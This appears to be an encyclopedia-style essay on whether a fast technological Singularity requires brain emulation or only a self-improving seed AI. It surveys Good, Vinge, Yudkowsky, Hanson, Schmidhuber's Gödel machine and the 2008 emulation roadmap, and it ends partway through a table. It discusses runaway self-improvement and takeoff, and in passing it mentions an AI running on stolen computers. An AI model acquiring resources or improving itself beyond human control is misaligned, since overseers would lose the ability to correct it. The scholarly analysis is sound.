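# Whether a fast Singularity needs full emulation of humans or only a few key technologies such as a seed AI

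## What a fast Singularity is, and what might have to be built first

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical period in which greater-than-human intelligence drives very rapid change. That intelligence might belong to a computer program, a network of machines and their users, or people with improved brains. Writers disagree about how fast the change would be, how far anyone could foresee it, and what has to exist before it can start. Some think one modest program able to improve itself would be enough. Others think copying a human brain into software is the safest route. Still others believe technical progress comes from whole societies, so nothing the size of a person or a room could start runaway change.

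The term "Singularity" comes from mathematics and physics. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, the mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge (2005) explained that a mathematical singularity is a place where some regularity breaks down, and a physical singularity is a place where the rules change profoundly. Nothing has to become infinite in either case.

### Good's intelligence explosion

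Most forecasts of a fast Singularity rest on an argument by the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

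Good's definition and his premise about design establish that a better machine could follow. An explosion also requires the designers to improve at least as fast as the design problem gets harder. Good gave no rate for either, and later writers proposed growth formulas to try to fill that gap. His threshold also compares the machine with individuals, although people design computers in teams. A machine might be better at design than any single engineer at a chip company but worse than the company as a whole. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use a lower starting point, human-level AI, which in their definition leads fairly rapidly to systems that far surpass "biological humanity as a whole".

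Good had outlined a longer sequence of steps three years before his better-known paper. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he proposed that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably build one with the intelligence of a human baby at many times the expense, and one at the level of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor. Good used "explosive" development to mean progress far faster than in any science before.

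An editor of the volume added in brackets that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them. Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely. He guessed 1978 as the date, and in 1965 he still thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century. Both forecasts were wrong, but this counts only against his sense of timing, because his argument contains no date.

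### Vinge's routes

Good wrote about machines. Vinge widened the field in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. He listed four ways in which science might produce intelligence greater than human:

- computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single superhuman entity;
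- interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman;
- biology might find ways to improve the human intellect.

The first three depend largely on better computer hardware, and given the trend in hardware, Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought "intelligence amplification", his name for improving people through networks and interfaces, would very likely be much easier than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans, and people can build on a working mind without first having to find out what a mind is.

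The essay also distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of better quality. Vinge illustrated the difference by suggesting that a dog's mind, sped up by a computer, might not produce a single human insight even after a thousand years' worth of thought. In the email debate among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he granted that uploading, the transfer of a human mind into software, avoids most people's arguments that machine intelligence is impossible, but he added that its most conservative form yields only weak superhumanity.

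### Hard takeoff, soft takeoff and two meanings of "fast"

In the same debate, Vinge described three possible futures: no Singularity, or none that anyone could recognise; a hard takeoff; and a soft takeoff. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far greater capability. Vinge later said, in a 2005 talk, that a soft takeoff lasts years, and people might still argue afterwards about when it began and ended, while a hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious precursors. Roland Berger's interview with him, *Should we fear AI and singularity?*, gives looser ranges of a few months or a few hours for a hard takeoff and years or decades for a soft one. The looser ranges are more useful because few arguments in the field are precise enough to distinguish a week from a month.

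Vinge thought a hard takeoff was more likely than a soft one, but he hoped for a soft one. In September 1998 he ranked the possibilities as if he were betting on them, though he called the bet foolish. The first was a very hard takeoff from "fine-grained" distributed systems, meaning many small networked computers. It was neither a single self-improving program nor a copied brain. The second was no Singularity at all, because programmers never learn to manage the complexity of software. Intelligence amplification tied for third with a gentle merging of humanity and its machines into one superorganism.

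Replying to critics that year, Vinge reduced the Singularity to two points: superhuman intelligence looks achievable if technical progress continues, and its existence would make further progress harder to understand than past progress. He considered rapid change a plausible side effect, not part of the definition. Anyone who forecasts a *fast* Singularity is therefore adding a claim, which can mean either of two things.

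A fast Singularity can mean a fast rise in what one AI system can do, as in Good's argument. It can also mean fast change in the world economy, such as new goods, new factories, and output that doubles in months or years. Either could happen without the other. A program might go from mediocre to brilliant within a week, but its designs might then take years to build. A very large number of human-level programs might raise output quickly by doing a great deal of work, even if none of them improved.

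An exchange in the 1998 debate shows how the two meanings differ. Hal Finney suggested that computers might one day hold billions of times humanity's total brainpower, and that problem-solving ability might grow in proportion. The economist Robin Hanson replied that, even on generous assumptions, this gave a doubling time of perhaps two years, and he was unsure whether that was fast enough to be what Vinge had in mind. A two-year doubling is roughly ten times as fast as that of an economy growing by 3.5 per cent a year, which takes about twenty years to double. An economist would call that a revolution, but it is a soft takeoff on Vinge's scale. Finney had already suggested, in the message Hanson was answering, that growth rates might be the wrong measure, because laboratories could produce ideas much faster than society could absorb them. Hanson replied that economic growth had worked that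 way for a long time.

### How much must be reproduced?

The disagreement over speed rests on a disagreement about how much of what now produces technical progress people must rebuild in machine form before the process can run away. The answers fall into four groups, according to how much they say must be rebuilt.

The smallest thing that might have to be built first is a program less capable than a person. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, part of an online study guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives his definition of a "seed AI" as a modest AI that can bootstrap itself into an impressive one by improving its own architecture. This is called recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement makes the system better at finding the next. In *The Plan to Singularity*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000) proposed to reach the Singularity with a seed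 AI that enhances itself until it can decide what to do next. On this view, the builders need to supply only the ability to improve, and the AI develops the rest of its intelligence by using that ability.

The next largest thing that might have to be built first is a single human mind. Whole brain emulation, also called uploading, uses software to reproduce a particular brain's function by copying its structure in detail. According to the guide to Bostrom's book, this requires scanning a brain finely enough, turning the scans into a working model, and running the model on sufficient hardware. Bostrom thought incremental progress could deliver all three steps by very roughly the middle of this century. Good's first machine would be near this size too, though somewhat above any one person. He expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry based on principles borrowed from the brain,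 but he did not propose to copy any particular person's brain.

A laboratory or data centre is a still larger unit of progress, an organisation in which many researchers, human or artificial, divide the work and have instruments and compute (computing hardware and the time to use it) for their experiments. The line between such an organisation and a single mind is blurred. Good had already imagined machines communicating so closely that whether they were one machine or several would be a matter of definition.

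The largest answer is the world economy, including its accumulated knowledge and supply chains. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding argues that if a million times as many agents suddenly worked on better software, hardware production and energy would soon hold them back, and the task would again be to advance the economy as a whole. Whether intelligence can explode would then depend on whether the economy can. The "minimal group" is the smallest set of people, machines and knowledge that could keep developing technology indefinitely without outside help, and it falls between a laboratory and the whole economy in size. Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote a detailed roadmap for brain emulation, asked in 1998 how large this group would be.

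These sizes measure what the self-improving process has to contain, not the effort of making it. A seed AI might fit on one computer, but making that computer could still take chip factories on several continents, and an emulation needs microscopes and processors that no individual could build. All sides accept that the first such machine will be a product of the world economy. They disagree about how much the process would still need from that economy once it had started, and how long each delivery would take.

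### Sufficient, necessary and likeliest

The question of whether a fast Singularity needs brain emulation or only a few key technologies conflates three claims about a technology: that it is sufficient, that it is necessary, and that it is the most likely route. A technology is sufficient if a fast Singularity would follow once it exists in a world otherwise like the present one. It is necessary if no fast Singularity can happen without it. Calling it the most likely route is only a forecast and implies neither of the other claims.

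Whether brain emulation is a likely route to a fast Singularity is a separate question from whether it would be sufficient or necessary for one. The physicist Richard Jones argues that emulation is infeasible because it would have to simulate the brain at the level of molecules. If he is right, emulation is not a likely route, but a working emulation might still be sufficient if one existed. Emulation might also still be necessary, and anyone who believes it is must then conclude that no fast Singularity is coming.

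Opinions about likelihood also vary between groups. Bostrom and Vincent Müller surveyed several groups about which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and respondents could choose more than one. Among participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence, 46 per cent chose whole brain emulation, while none of the respondents from the hundred most cited authors in AI did.

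John Clark remarked in the 1998 debate that AI was one path to the Singularity and nanotechnology another, and that "you only need one path to go somewhere". This is a good reply to anyone who calls a particular technology necessary, but it does not show that any path will work. Bostrom's related point, that several possible routes make arrival more likely, is sound, although the gain shrinks if one obstacle blocks several routes at once. Vinge's runner-up scenario contains such an obstacle. He supposed, without asserting it, that the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each tenfold gain in hardware would then add the same amount of effectiveness, and computers, networks and interfaces would all stall together.

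The small-seed and large-society views contradict each other, because a seed program is not sufficient if someone must also rebuild a laboratory or an economy in machine form. Recommending emulation is compatible with the small-seed view, since a person can consider copying brains the safest course while believing that a seed AI would also work, and sooner.

### The 1998 discussion

*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the source of several of the remarks above, includes both of these opposing views. Hanson explains there that conversations about the Singularity tended to range so widely that no single point was properly examined, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did: Gregory Benford, Nick Bostrom, David Brin, Damien Broderick, Alexander Chislenko, Hanson himself, Peter McCluskey, Max More, Michael Nielsen, Mitchell Porter, Anders Sandberg, Damien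 Sullivan and Eliezer Yudkowsky. They included novelists, philosophers, an economist and a quantum theorist. Hanson also invited the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the roboticist Hans Moravec and Good, but none of them commented.

Vinge answered each contributor, and from 6 to 20 September the argument continued publicly on the Extropians email list, a forum for people interested in radical technological change, where Finney, Clark and others joined in. Hanson had hoped that Vinge's concept would be specific enough to focus the debate, and he complained that Vinge would neither elaborate on nor defend his opinions about speed. Yudkowsky was willing to do both, starting from a program far less capable than a person.

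## The case for a small seed AI

The argument that a single seed AI could start a fast Singularity has four premises:

1. The abilities that improve AI already exist in objects the size of a person, or of a roomful of people and equipment.
2. At the start, a machine needs only the abilities used in designing AI.
3. The machine can read, buy or hire what it needs from the rest of civilisation, so nobody has to reproduce civilisation in machine form.
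4. Whatever the machine lacks at first, it gains as it grows.

If all four are true, the builders need to make something no larger than a research group, and possibly much smaller.

### How much each premise has to bear

Human brains can design AI, and no known law of physics stops a machine of similar size from doing the same, which suggests that a seed AI could be small. In the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "brain in a box in a basement" for a scenario in which a programming team combines some new insights of its own with published ones, works in its basement for a while, and produces an AI smart enough to reprogram itself.

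The people who design AI can fit in one room, but their ability to do it depends on things outside the room, such as their schooling and the work of colleagues elsewhere. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that large groups of people combine their thinking inefficiently, and he cites the chess match that Garry Kasparov won against a team called "The World". Chess favours his argument because a player needs only the position on the board, whereas an AI researcher needs chips, data and electricity.

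Starting with only the abilities used in AI design would spare the builders some work, since the machine would not have to cook, drive or persuade a committee. But the remaining work might not be much less, because AI researchers read papers, choose experiments and notice when a result looks wrong, and those skills could amount to most of what people mean by general intelligence.

The premise about buying and hiring matters because long deliveries would slow the process. In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, the AI makes large gains using computers it already has or can rent quickly, without waiting for new chip factories. He compares an investment that returns a hundredfold in one year with one that returns 0.1 per cent in one hour. If the AI could reinvest the hourly gain every time, its stake would grow about 6,300-fold in a year, so it would do better to rewrite its code than to build a factory.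 The calculation assumes the AI finds a new 0.1 per cent improvement 8,760 times in a row.

The Foresight Institute's *Singularity part 3* raises the economic objection to this premise that an AI, like any investor, must allocate its resources for the best return. An AI running on a laboratory's equipment could spend all its time on self-improvement, but only within the laboratory's limited means. The article assumes for the sake of argument that an AI invests 10 per cent of its resources in improving itself, an estimated thousand times the rate at which human society invests in improving AI. According to the article, an AI on stolen computers probably could not put more than that into basic research. The objection shows that an AI would have limited resources for self-improvement, but it could still grow quickly if each improvement were large.

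The argument depends most on the premise that the AI gains what it lacks as it grows. A group of human AI researchers already satisfies the other three, because they fit in a room, can do the work, and can read, buy and hire. Such groups existed for decades without starting an intelligence explosion. A seed AI would differ from them because it could use its discoveries to change how it thinks. The argument works only if those changes are large and frequent enough to keep the process going.

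Yudkowsky and Hanson identified this weak point in September 1998. Hanson described Yudkowsky's analysis as resting on "a few big wins", meaning a few changes that each greatly raise intelligence. In an email titled *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) accepted that a lack of big wins would probably count against every version of the Singularity, not only his own.

Growth might also continue through many smaller gains. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* describes around thirty sublevels at which an AI could improve itself, from its hardware to its master algorithm. Returns at each sublevel would shrink, but gains at different sublevels could multiply. If each of the thirty doubled the AI's performance, the total gain would be about a billionfold. If each added 10%, it would be about seventeenfold. The total would be smaller if some sublevels removed the same inefficiency,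 because their gains would overlap.

### Yudkowsky's trajectory of 1998

In a comment in Hanson's 1998 discussion, Yudkowsky answered doubts that anyone could program a human-equivalent AI by writing that "seed AIs don't have to be human-equivalent. An acorn is not a tree." He wrote that programmers could also cheat by taking code from DNA, observing developing brains, or building AIs out of human neurons. He thought the final runaway could take a fraction of a second and start from a seed "far less than human".

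A seed AI would draw on libraries and rented computers much as an acorn draws water and minerals from its surroundings. But an acorn already contains the genetic instructions for an oak, while a seed AI would have to work out how to become more intelligent.

Contributors to the discussion had only 1,500 words each, and Yudkowsky gave his reasons in a longer reply. The philosopher Max More had no doubt that human-level AI would arrive at some point, but he doubted that drastically superhuman AI would follow at once. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, called this the best objection anyone had raised, and he answered it by relating three properties of a seed AI:

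- power, the computing resources it has;
- intelligence, which depends on its power and its efficiency;
- efficiency, the level of intelligence it can reach with a given amount of power.

In the short term, computing power is constant or has a fixed maximum, so the AI has to grow by improving its code. As it becomes more intelligent, it can optimise its code better, which makes it more efficient and therefore more intelligent.

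A simple series shows when this loop runs away. Suppose the first improvement adds one unit of intelligence, and each unit gained leads to *g* more. The total gain is 1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + ..., which equals 1/(1 − *g*) when *g* is less than 1. If *g* is 0.5, the AI gains two units in total. If *g* is 0.9, it gains ten. If *g* is 1 or more, the total has no limit. Yudkowsky used the term "bottleneck" for the point where the increments become too small to continue. He used "Transcend Point" for the point where each increment produces another at least as large, or at least large enough to sustain the reaction.

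In 2013, Yudkowsky expressed the same condition using *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces in a pile of uranium. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1. In the first artificial reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because some neutrons came out only after a delay. With the same *k* but no delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. For a fast Singularity, the wait between improvements matters as much as their size, which is why Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could improve without new chip factories.

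In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky expected the main bottleneck to come before the AI understood its own architecture, the overall plan of how its parts work together. Until then it could only make its existing abilities run better, and he noted that EURISKO, an early program that could modify itself, could not program new domains. An AI that understood its architecture could design new abilities. It might have what he called a "codic cortex", a part specialised for program code as the visual cortex is for sight, that would let it perceive code directly, without a programming language. He guessed that this bottleneck would probably be the last, but attached "no great force" to the claim.

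He also admitted that the trajectory could stall, "quite possibly exactly at human intelligence levels". All humans operate at roughly the same level, he reasoned, and that level might be a bottleneck for every intelligence. He answered that people do not wire their own brains. Genes build the process that does, and it is far less intelligent than a person. If human brains have hit a bottleneck, it could be a limit of that process, and we could infer little from it about what a human-level programmer could do with its own code.

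This reply removes one reason to expect a stall at the human level, but it does not show that an AI would get past that level. Yudkowsky himself described another way an AI could stall, based on computing power. A crude seed AI might need a hundred times the power of a human brain to run. Once it learned to use that power efficiently, it would have plenty to spare and could grow very quickly. But if human programmers wrote efficient code from the start, the AI might reach human ability on a tenth of a brain's power and have nothing left over. It could then stay at the human level for years, through two or three doublings of computing power. He thought such a stall could last ten years at most, but he did not derive the figure. A ten-year pause would fit a soft takeoff better than a hard one.

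Yudkowsky knew that deciding between these possibilities required a design. In another September 1998 email to Hanson, under the same heading, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that nobody could challenge or support the idea of a seed AI without a specific AI architecture. He had a detailed proposal for one, called *Coding a Transhuman AI*, but only a working program could reveal the value of *g*.

### What a seed would have to contain

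In July 2000, supporters of the idea founded the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In a note added to *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky wrote that the institute planned for a private research team to design a seed AI in three stages. He had earlier thought of starting a whole AI industry, but now thought this might be unnecessary.

He set out what general intelligence consists of in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which he wrote in 2002 and published as a chapter of a book five years later. Yudkowsky (2007) describes general intelligence there as a large system of specialised processes that depend on one another, and he arranges them in five levels:

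- code, the lowest level, on which everything else runs;
- sensory modalities, such as vision;
- concepts;
- thoughts;
- deliberation.

Each level depends on those below it. Deliberation consists of sequences of thoughts, thoughts combine concepts, and a mind forms concepts from sensory input. An AI's senses need not be human. The codic cortex that Yudkowsky imagined in 1998, for example, would be a sensory modality for code.

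*Singularity Institute releases Levels of Organization*, the Foresight Institute's announcement of the paper, notes that the paper's final part discusses recursive self-improvement and seed AI. Yudkowsky argues there that AIs could have several fundamental advantages over evolved minds, especially in improving themselves. This supports the premise that an AI can gain abilities it lacks. The rest of the paper makes it harder to believe that a seed can do without most human abilities. If the processes behind intelligence depend on one another, a team may be unable to build only the ones used in AI design. The seed might still fit on one computer, but most of its many parts would have to work before any were useful.

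Yudkowsky (2006) said in a mailing-list message, *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, that many of his opinions had changed since 2002, although he still considered the paper a decent hypothesis about how *human* general intelligence evolved. The paper is therefore better evidence of how he once thought intelligence was put together than of what a seed AI would need.

### The small genome

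Human DNA has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so carries two bits, which makes about 750 megabytes in total. At the 2011 debate, according to the *Partial Transcript*, Yudkowsky argued that at least 90 per cent of this was junk and that only about 30,000 genes served the whole body. On his figures, the instructions for a brain take up less than 75 megabytes. He concluded that the brain was "simply not a very complicated artifact" compared with the operating system Windows Vista, though it used its complexity far more effectively. He also said that each side of the cerebral cortex had only 52 major areas.

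Readers of the transcript disagreed about how much of the genome is junk. One pointed out that DNA outside the genes contains switches and other sequences that control when genes are active. Another replied that these probably take up even less space than the genes do, and that a comparison with the mouse genome shows natural selection preserving at least 5 per cent of human DNA, of which researchers could explain about 2 per cent. This disagreement hardly affects the argument, because 750 megabytes is a modest size for software even if every byte matters.

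More importantly, DNA builds a brain only inside a living cell. The length of any set of instructions depends on the machine that reads them, and a cell, as one reader wrote, is an enormously complex collection of molecular machinery. Programmers would have to write out some of what the cell supplies. They could also leave out many of the genome's instructions, since a seed AI needs no blood vessels and does not have to grow from an embryo. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the genome gives only a rough idea of how long the program would be.

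The genome also describes only a newborn's brain. It contains no calculus or programming, which people learn from others over many years. A seed AI could still be small if it can learn what it needs by reading, but the small figure is for a system that needs a long education before it can design AI.

The genome is evidence that a seed AI could be small once somebody knew how to write it, but it doesn't show how long people would take to learn how. A password can be short and still take longer than the age of the universe to guess. Yudkowsky himself cites a rough estimate that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms lived before evolution produced humans. One reader of the debate transcript observed that a megabyte containing a thousand deep insights would be far harder to understand than a petabyte, a billion times as much, containing ten insights and many descriptions of parts. In the debate, Yudkowsky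 guessed that AI needed about ten more insights as large as the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. He based this on his reading in cognitive science and called it more an intuition than something he could easily quantify.

### From apes to humans

Yudkowsky's other biological argument, about growth, starts from the split between humans and chimpanzees about five million years ago, which he thinks left too little time for major changes to the brain's architecture. The two species have almost exactly the same brain areas, although some of ours are larger. In the *Partial Transcript*, he called human intelligence "the last layer of icing on the cake". Yet chimpanzees do no science, and four of them cannot do the work of one human, even though a human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. If a small change in design made so much difference, small changes might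 also greatly improve a seed AI.

Yudkowsky develops this argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He argues that if intelligence became much harder to improve as it rose, each step in human evolution should have taken far longer than the one before. But he estimates that about 3.2 million years separated *Australopithecus*, an early ape-like ancestor, from *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million separated *Homo erectus* from modern humans. He accepts that these are just three named points in the fossil record, but he thinks brain sizes, tools and campfires also suggest steady or slightly accelerating progress.

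Evolution made this progress with a method that hardly changed. A seed AI would use its own intelligence to make the same progress, so each improvement would make it better at improving itself. Yudkowsky therefore expects a self-improving mind either to get stuck at a low level or to start improving very fast, with only a narrow range in between.

Selection for intelligence may have become stronger as our ancestors competed more with their brains and less with their bodies. Progress could then have looked steady even though each improvement was becoming harder to find. Yudkowsky answers with a result from population genetics. If a mutation raises the average fitness of its carriers by a fraction *s*, the chance that it spreads through the whole population is about 2*s*, and in a population of size *N* the spread takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations. With an advantage of 3 per cent and a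 population of 500,000, the chance is 6 per cent and the spread takes about 875 generations. With an advantage of 0.3 per cent, the chance falls to 0.6 per cent and the spread takes about 8,750 generations. Progress would have nearly stopped if the benefits of successive mutations had shrunk that much.

However, the formula measures reproductive success, while the argument is about intelligence. If people strongly preferred the cleverest available mate, a very small gain in intelligence could have led to many more descendants. Yudkowsky concedes this and notes that a machine working on a scientific problem gets no such bonus for being slightly smarter.

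The difference between apes and humans may also have come from a one-time change, when people began to pass on what they learned in speech and writing and knowledge accumulated over generations. An AI that already has access to everything people have written cannot cross that threshold again. Yudkowsky replies that humans may be barely over it, since machines could copy complete skills from one to another or make thousands of copies of one brilliant mind. But he acknowledges that going from no accumulation to a little might be worth more than going from a little to a lot. He cites the printing press as evidence against a single threshold, because the gains that followed it seem well above those from speech or writing. That is a reason to expect further gains from better communication, but it is not evidence about redesigning a brain.

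Our evolutionary record may also hide how unlikely some steps toward intelligence were, because nobody is there to notice on planets where intelligence never evolved. Yudkowsky compares this with a crowd of lockpickers who each have five hours to open five very difficult locks. The few who succeed will have spent about the same time on each, even if one lock normally takes ten hours and another a hundred. Similarly, very unlikely steps in the evolution of intelligence should be spread fairly evenly over Earth's history. The time from *Australopithecus* to modern humans is too short to contain one, and so, very probably, is the time from mouse-like ancestors to humans. This supports his case for rapid growth above the level of a mouse, but a seed AI that started lower might still run into a step whose difficulty is hidden in the record.

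The larger gap in the argument is that natural selection, rather than the intelligence of *Homo erectus*, produced all the improvements. The record is evidence that a process with constant and very limited design ability could get from apes to humans in a few million years by trying out a vast number of bodies, but not that a mind at the level of an ape could find the same improvements in itself.

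### How capable the seed must be

Yudkowsky asks what is the least that could start an intelligence explosion. He argues that Good's ultraintelligent machine, which surpasses every person at everything, would be more than enough. Natural selection cannot plan or write a paper on computer science, yet it produced human intelligence, so in principle a designer needs very little sophistication if it can make enough attempts. Human engineers need far fewer attempts because they choose them well. An AI with less insight than a computer scientist might still succeed by making more attempts, and it might need fewer than evolution did because it would choose them better. Unlike evolution, it could also use each improvement to search for the next.

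He also describes how this could fail. An optimising compiler makes other programs run faster, but running it repeatedly on its own code does not produce an intelligent machine. Similarly, he suggests, mice might do no better than chance at modifying mice. In that case, human researchers would have to keep improving the AI themselves until it could do competitive computer science.

As an upper limit, Yudkowsky imagined an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, running fast and exploring many lines of thought at once. If that machine could not design something better than itself, he argued, then humans could not either. His median estimate of what it would take to start an explosion, which he said came mostly from ignorance, was "somewhere in the middle", well above an improved compiler and significantly below this fast von Neumann. That range runs from a narrow programming tool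 to something close to a brilliant scientist, and only its lower part would be a small seed in the 1998 sense.

### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber approached self-improvement as a mathematical problem. His Gödel machine is a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. *Seed AI*, a reference page on the online forum LessWrong, treats the Gödel machine as a rigorous specification of a seed AI.

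The machine starts with axioms, which are statements it takes as given. They describe its hardware, its initial program, what it may assume about its surroundings, and a utility function, which scores outcomes. One part of the program searches for a proof that the machine can expect a higher score if it switches to a particular new program now than if it keeps its present program and continues searching. When it finds one, the machine switches. The new program may differ in every respect, including how it searches for proofs. Because the machine compares each rewrite with waiting for a better one, it does not accept a small gain that would prevent a larger one later, as far as its axioms can establish this.

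This seed is very small, since its first program could be short and it needs no knowledge of engineering, language or history beyond what its axioms contain. It shows that the idea of a program that improves itself in a well-defined way is not contradictory.

But the machine doesn't change itself until it finds a proof, and no theorem guarantees that it will find one soon. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. If the machine writes proofs with ten symbols, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of a hundred symbols, and a useful proof about a complicated program could be far longer. A better search method would reduce the number of strings to check, but the machine would first have to be given that method or find it using the slower one.

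Some good rewrites may also have no proof at all. Kurt Gödel, after whom the machine is named, showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A more practical problem is that programmers usually learn whether a change helps by trying it. A new learning method may work well on most real-world problems, but a machine can prove this only if its axioms already describe the world in enough detail. A Gödel machine could therefore run its first program forever and still be working as designed. Even after one successful rewrite, the next may not come sooner.

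Yudkowsky expects a similar delay in projects that put safety first, because they might require the AI to prove that each change preserves important features of its design. He thinks the delay would probably be large and leave these projects at a disadvantage against less careful competitors. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys the wider field of self-improving software and includes limits on computation among the things that restrict it. A small seed AI would not necessarily improve quickly. The Gödel machine, for example, is very small but could take longer than the age of the universe to improve.

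### Loosemore and Goertzel's threshold

*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore, 2011), an essay by the AI researcher Richard Loosemore and his colleague Ben Goertzel, sets a more demanding starting point. Its one absolute prerequisite for an explosion is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) smart enough to understand its own design. General intelligence in the weakest sense would not be enough, because a machine that could run a household might, like many people, be unable to work in an AGI research laboratory. Until a machine could do that work, progress would depend on how deeply and how fast humans could think, and the result would be "growth as usual". The essay dates the start of the explosion from when a sufficiently well-qualified AGI begins work at the laboratory.

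Loosemore and Goertzel do not count the years of building and training before that moment, and they do not say how long those years would last. In their account people do this work, whereas Yudkowsky's 1998 seed would do much of it itself, starting from below the human level. Loosemore and Goertzel also reject the idea of a lone inventor finishing the machine in a garden shed, because one person is unlikely to outpace whole teams and a team is unlikely to keep such a long project secret.

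Their prerequisite rests on an inference. Some humans would understand how an AGI works, and an AGI has all the broad kinds of intelligence that humans have, so a sufficiently able AGI could understand it too. This assumes that its builders understand what they have built. Yudkowsky thought an explosion might begin, among other ways, with a "soup" of programs that modify themselves while another program selects the best, and the people running it might not know why the winner worked. Natural selection also produced brains without any understanding of how they work. Understanding may therefore be unnecessary in principle, though it is the only known way to design intelligence without an enormous number of trials.

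The higher bar makes the rest of their argument easier to accept. A machine that can do an AI researcher's job can by definition contribute to AI research, whereas nobody knows whether a program well below that level can improve itself for long. But the higher bar also makes the small-seed view less distinctive, because the machine needs nearly all the abilities of a highly trained person before an intelligence explosion begins.

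It also leaves the speed mostly open. Loosemore and Goertzel are interested in a rise from the human level to between a hundred and a thousand times that level, measured by the rate of discovery. At a thousand times, an AGI could go from high-school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. But they would still call the process an explosion if it took a century. They think the first AGI could take five years to double its intelligence if it needed a rare and expensive supercomputer, since manufacturers could perhaps make hundreds of such machines with great effort but not a million in a couple of years. If it ran on ordinary computers and open-source software, doubling might take only two months.

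A working copy of an AI researcher's brain could also meet their threshold, without anyone writing an AGI from scratch. It could do AI research even if nobody had discovered the principles on which the brain works.

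## The case for emulating human brains

Brain emulation appeals to people who doubt that anyone will soon discover how intelligence works. To build a seed AI, programmers have to find out which processes let a mind learn and invent. Engineers could instead copy a brain, which requires knowing what its parts are, how they connect, and how each part responds to the others. If the copy is accurate enough, it should be intelligent even if the engineers can't explain why.

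Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out this idea in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that followed a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. On their hypothesis, the builders need a database of low-level facts about a brain, plus the "local update rules" by which each part changes from one moment to the next. They do not need to know why a particular patch of cortex is laid out as it is. If the brain forms concepts through synchronised waves of activity, for example, a correct model of the neurons will produce those waves even though nobody programmed them in. The builders would still need some knowledge of brain function to decide which data to collect and to check whether the copy works.

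Sandberg and Bostrom also thought emulation had a clearer endpoint than AI. Engineers can compare their current microscopes and computers with those emulation requires, whereas in 2008 nobody had a good measure of how far AI was from success. This is a reason to consider emulation the surest route, but it doesn't show that emulation is the quickest.

The hypothesis depends on "scale separation", which means that large-scale behaviour does not depend on every small-scale detail. A physicist can predict how a laser behaves without following each atom, and a programmer can follow the bits in a computer and ignore the electric currents. But nobody can predict the large swirls in a turbulent fluid without simulating the small ones. If the brain resembles a turbulent fluid at every scale, emulation is infeasible. Richard Jones objects that an emulation would have to work at the level of molecules,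 which would mean the separation occurs at too small a scale to be useful.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that an emulation would be an AI. Some critics reply that brains do things no ordinary computer can do, such as exploit unusual quantum processes. Chalmers answers that engineers could build an artificial system that exploits the same processes. This preserves his conclusion that AI is possible, but it weakens the case for a *fast* Singularity, because a special quantum device might be much harder to copy and speed up than software.

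### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom divide brain emulation into scanning, translation and simulation. Technicians would preserve a brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them under a microscope. Software would then line up the images, trace each neuron, find the synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals) and estimate the strength of each one. Finally, a computer would run the model together with a simulated body and surroundings, which need only a tiny share of the computing power.

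The difficulty of emulating a brain depends on how much detail the copy must contain. The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, from broad mental functions to quantum interactions. The table shows six of them, with the memory and calculations per second (FLOPS) needed to emulate a human brain in real time. The last two columns show when Sandberg and Bostrom expected a million dollars to buy that much processing power, first if the trend for supercomputers continued and then if the slower trend for ordinary computers did.

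| Level | What the model keeps track of | Memory (terabytes) | FLOPS | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2023 |
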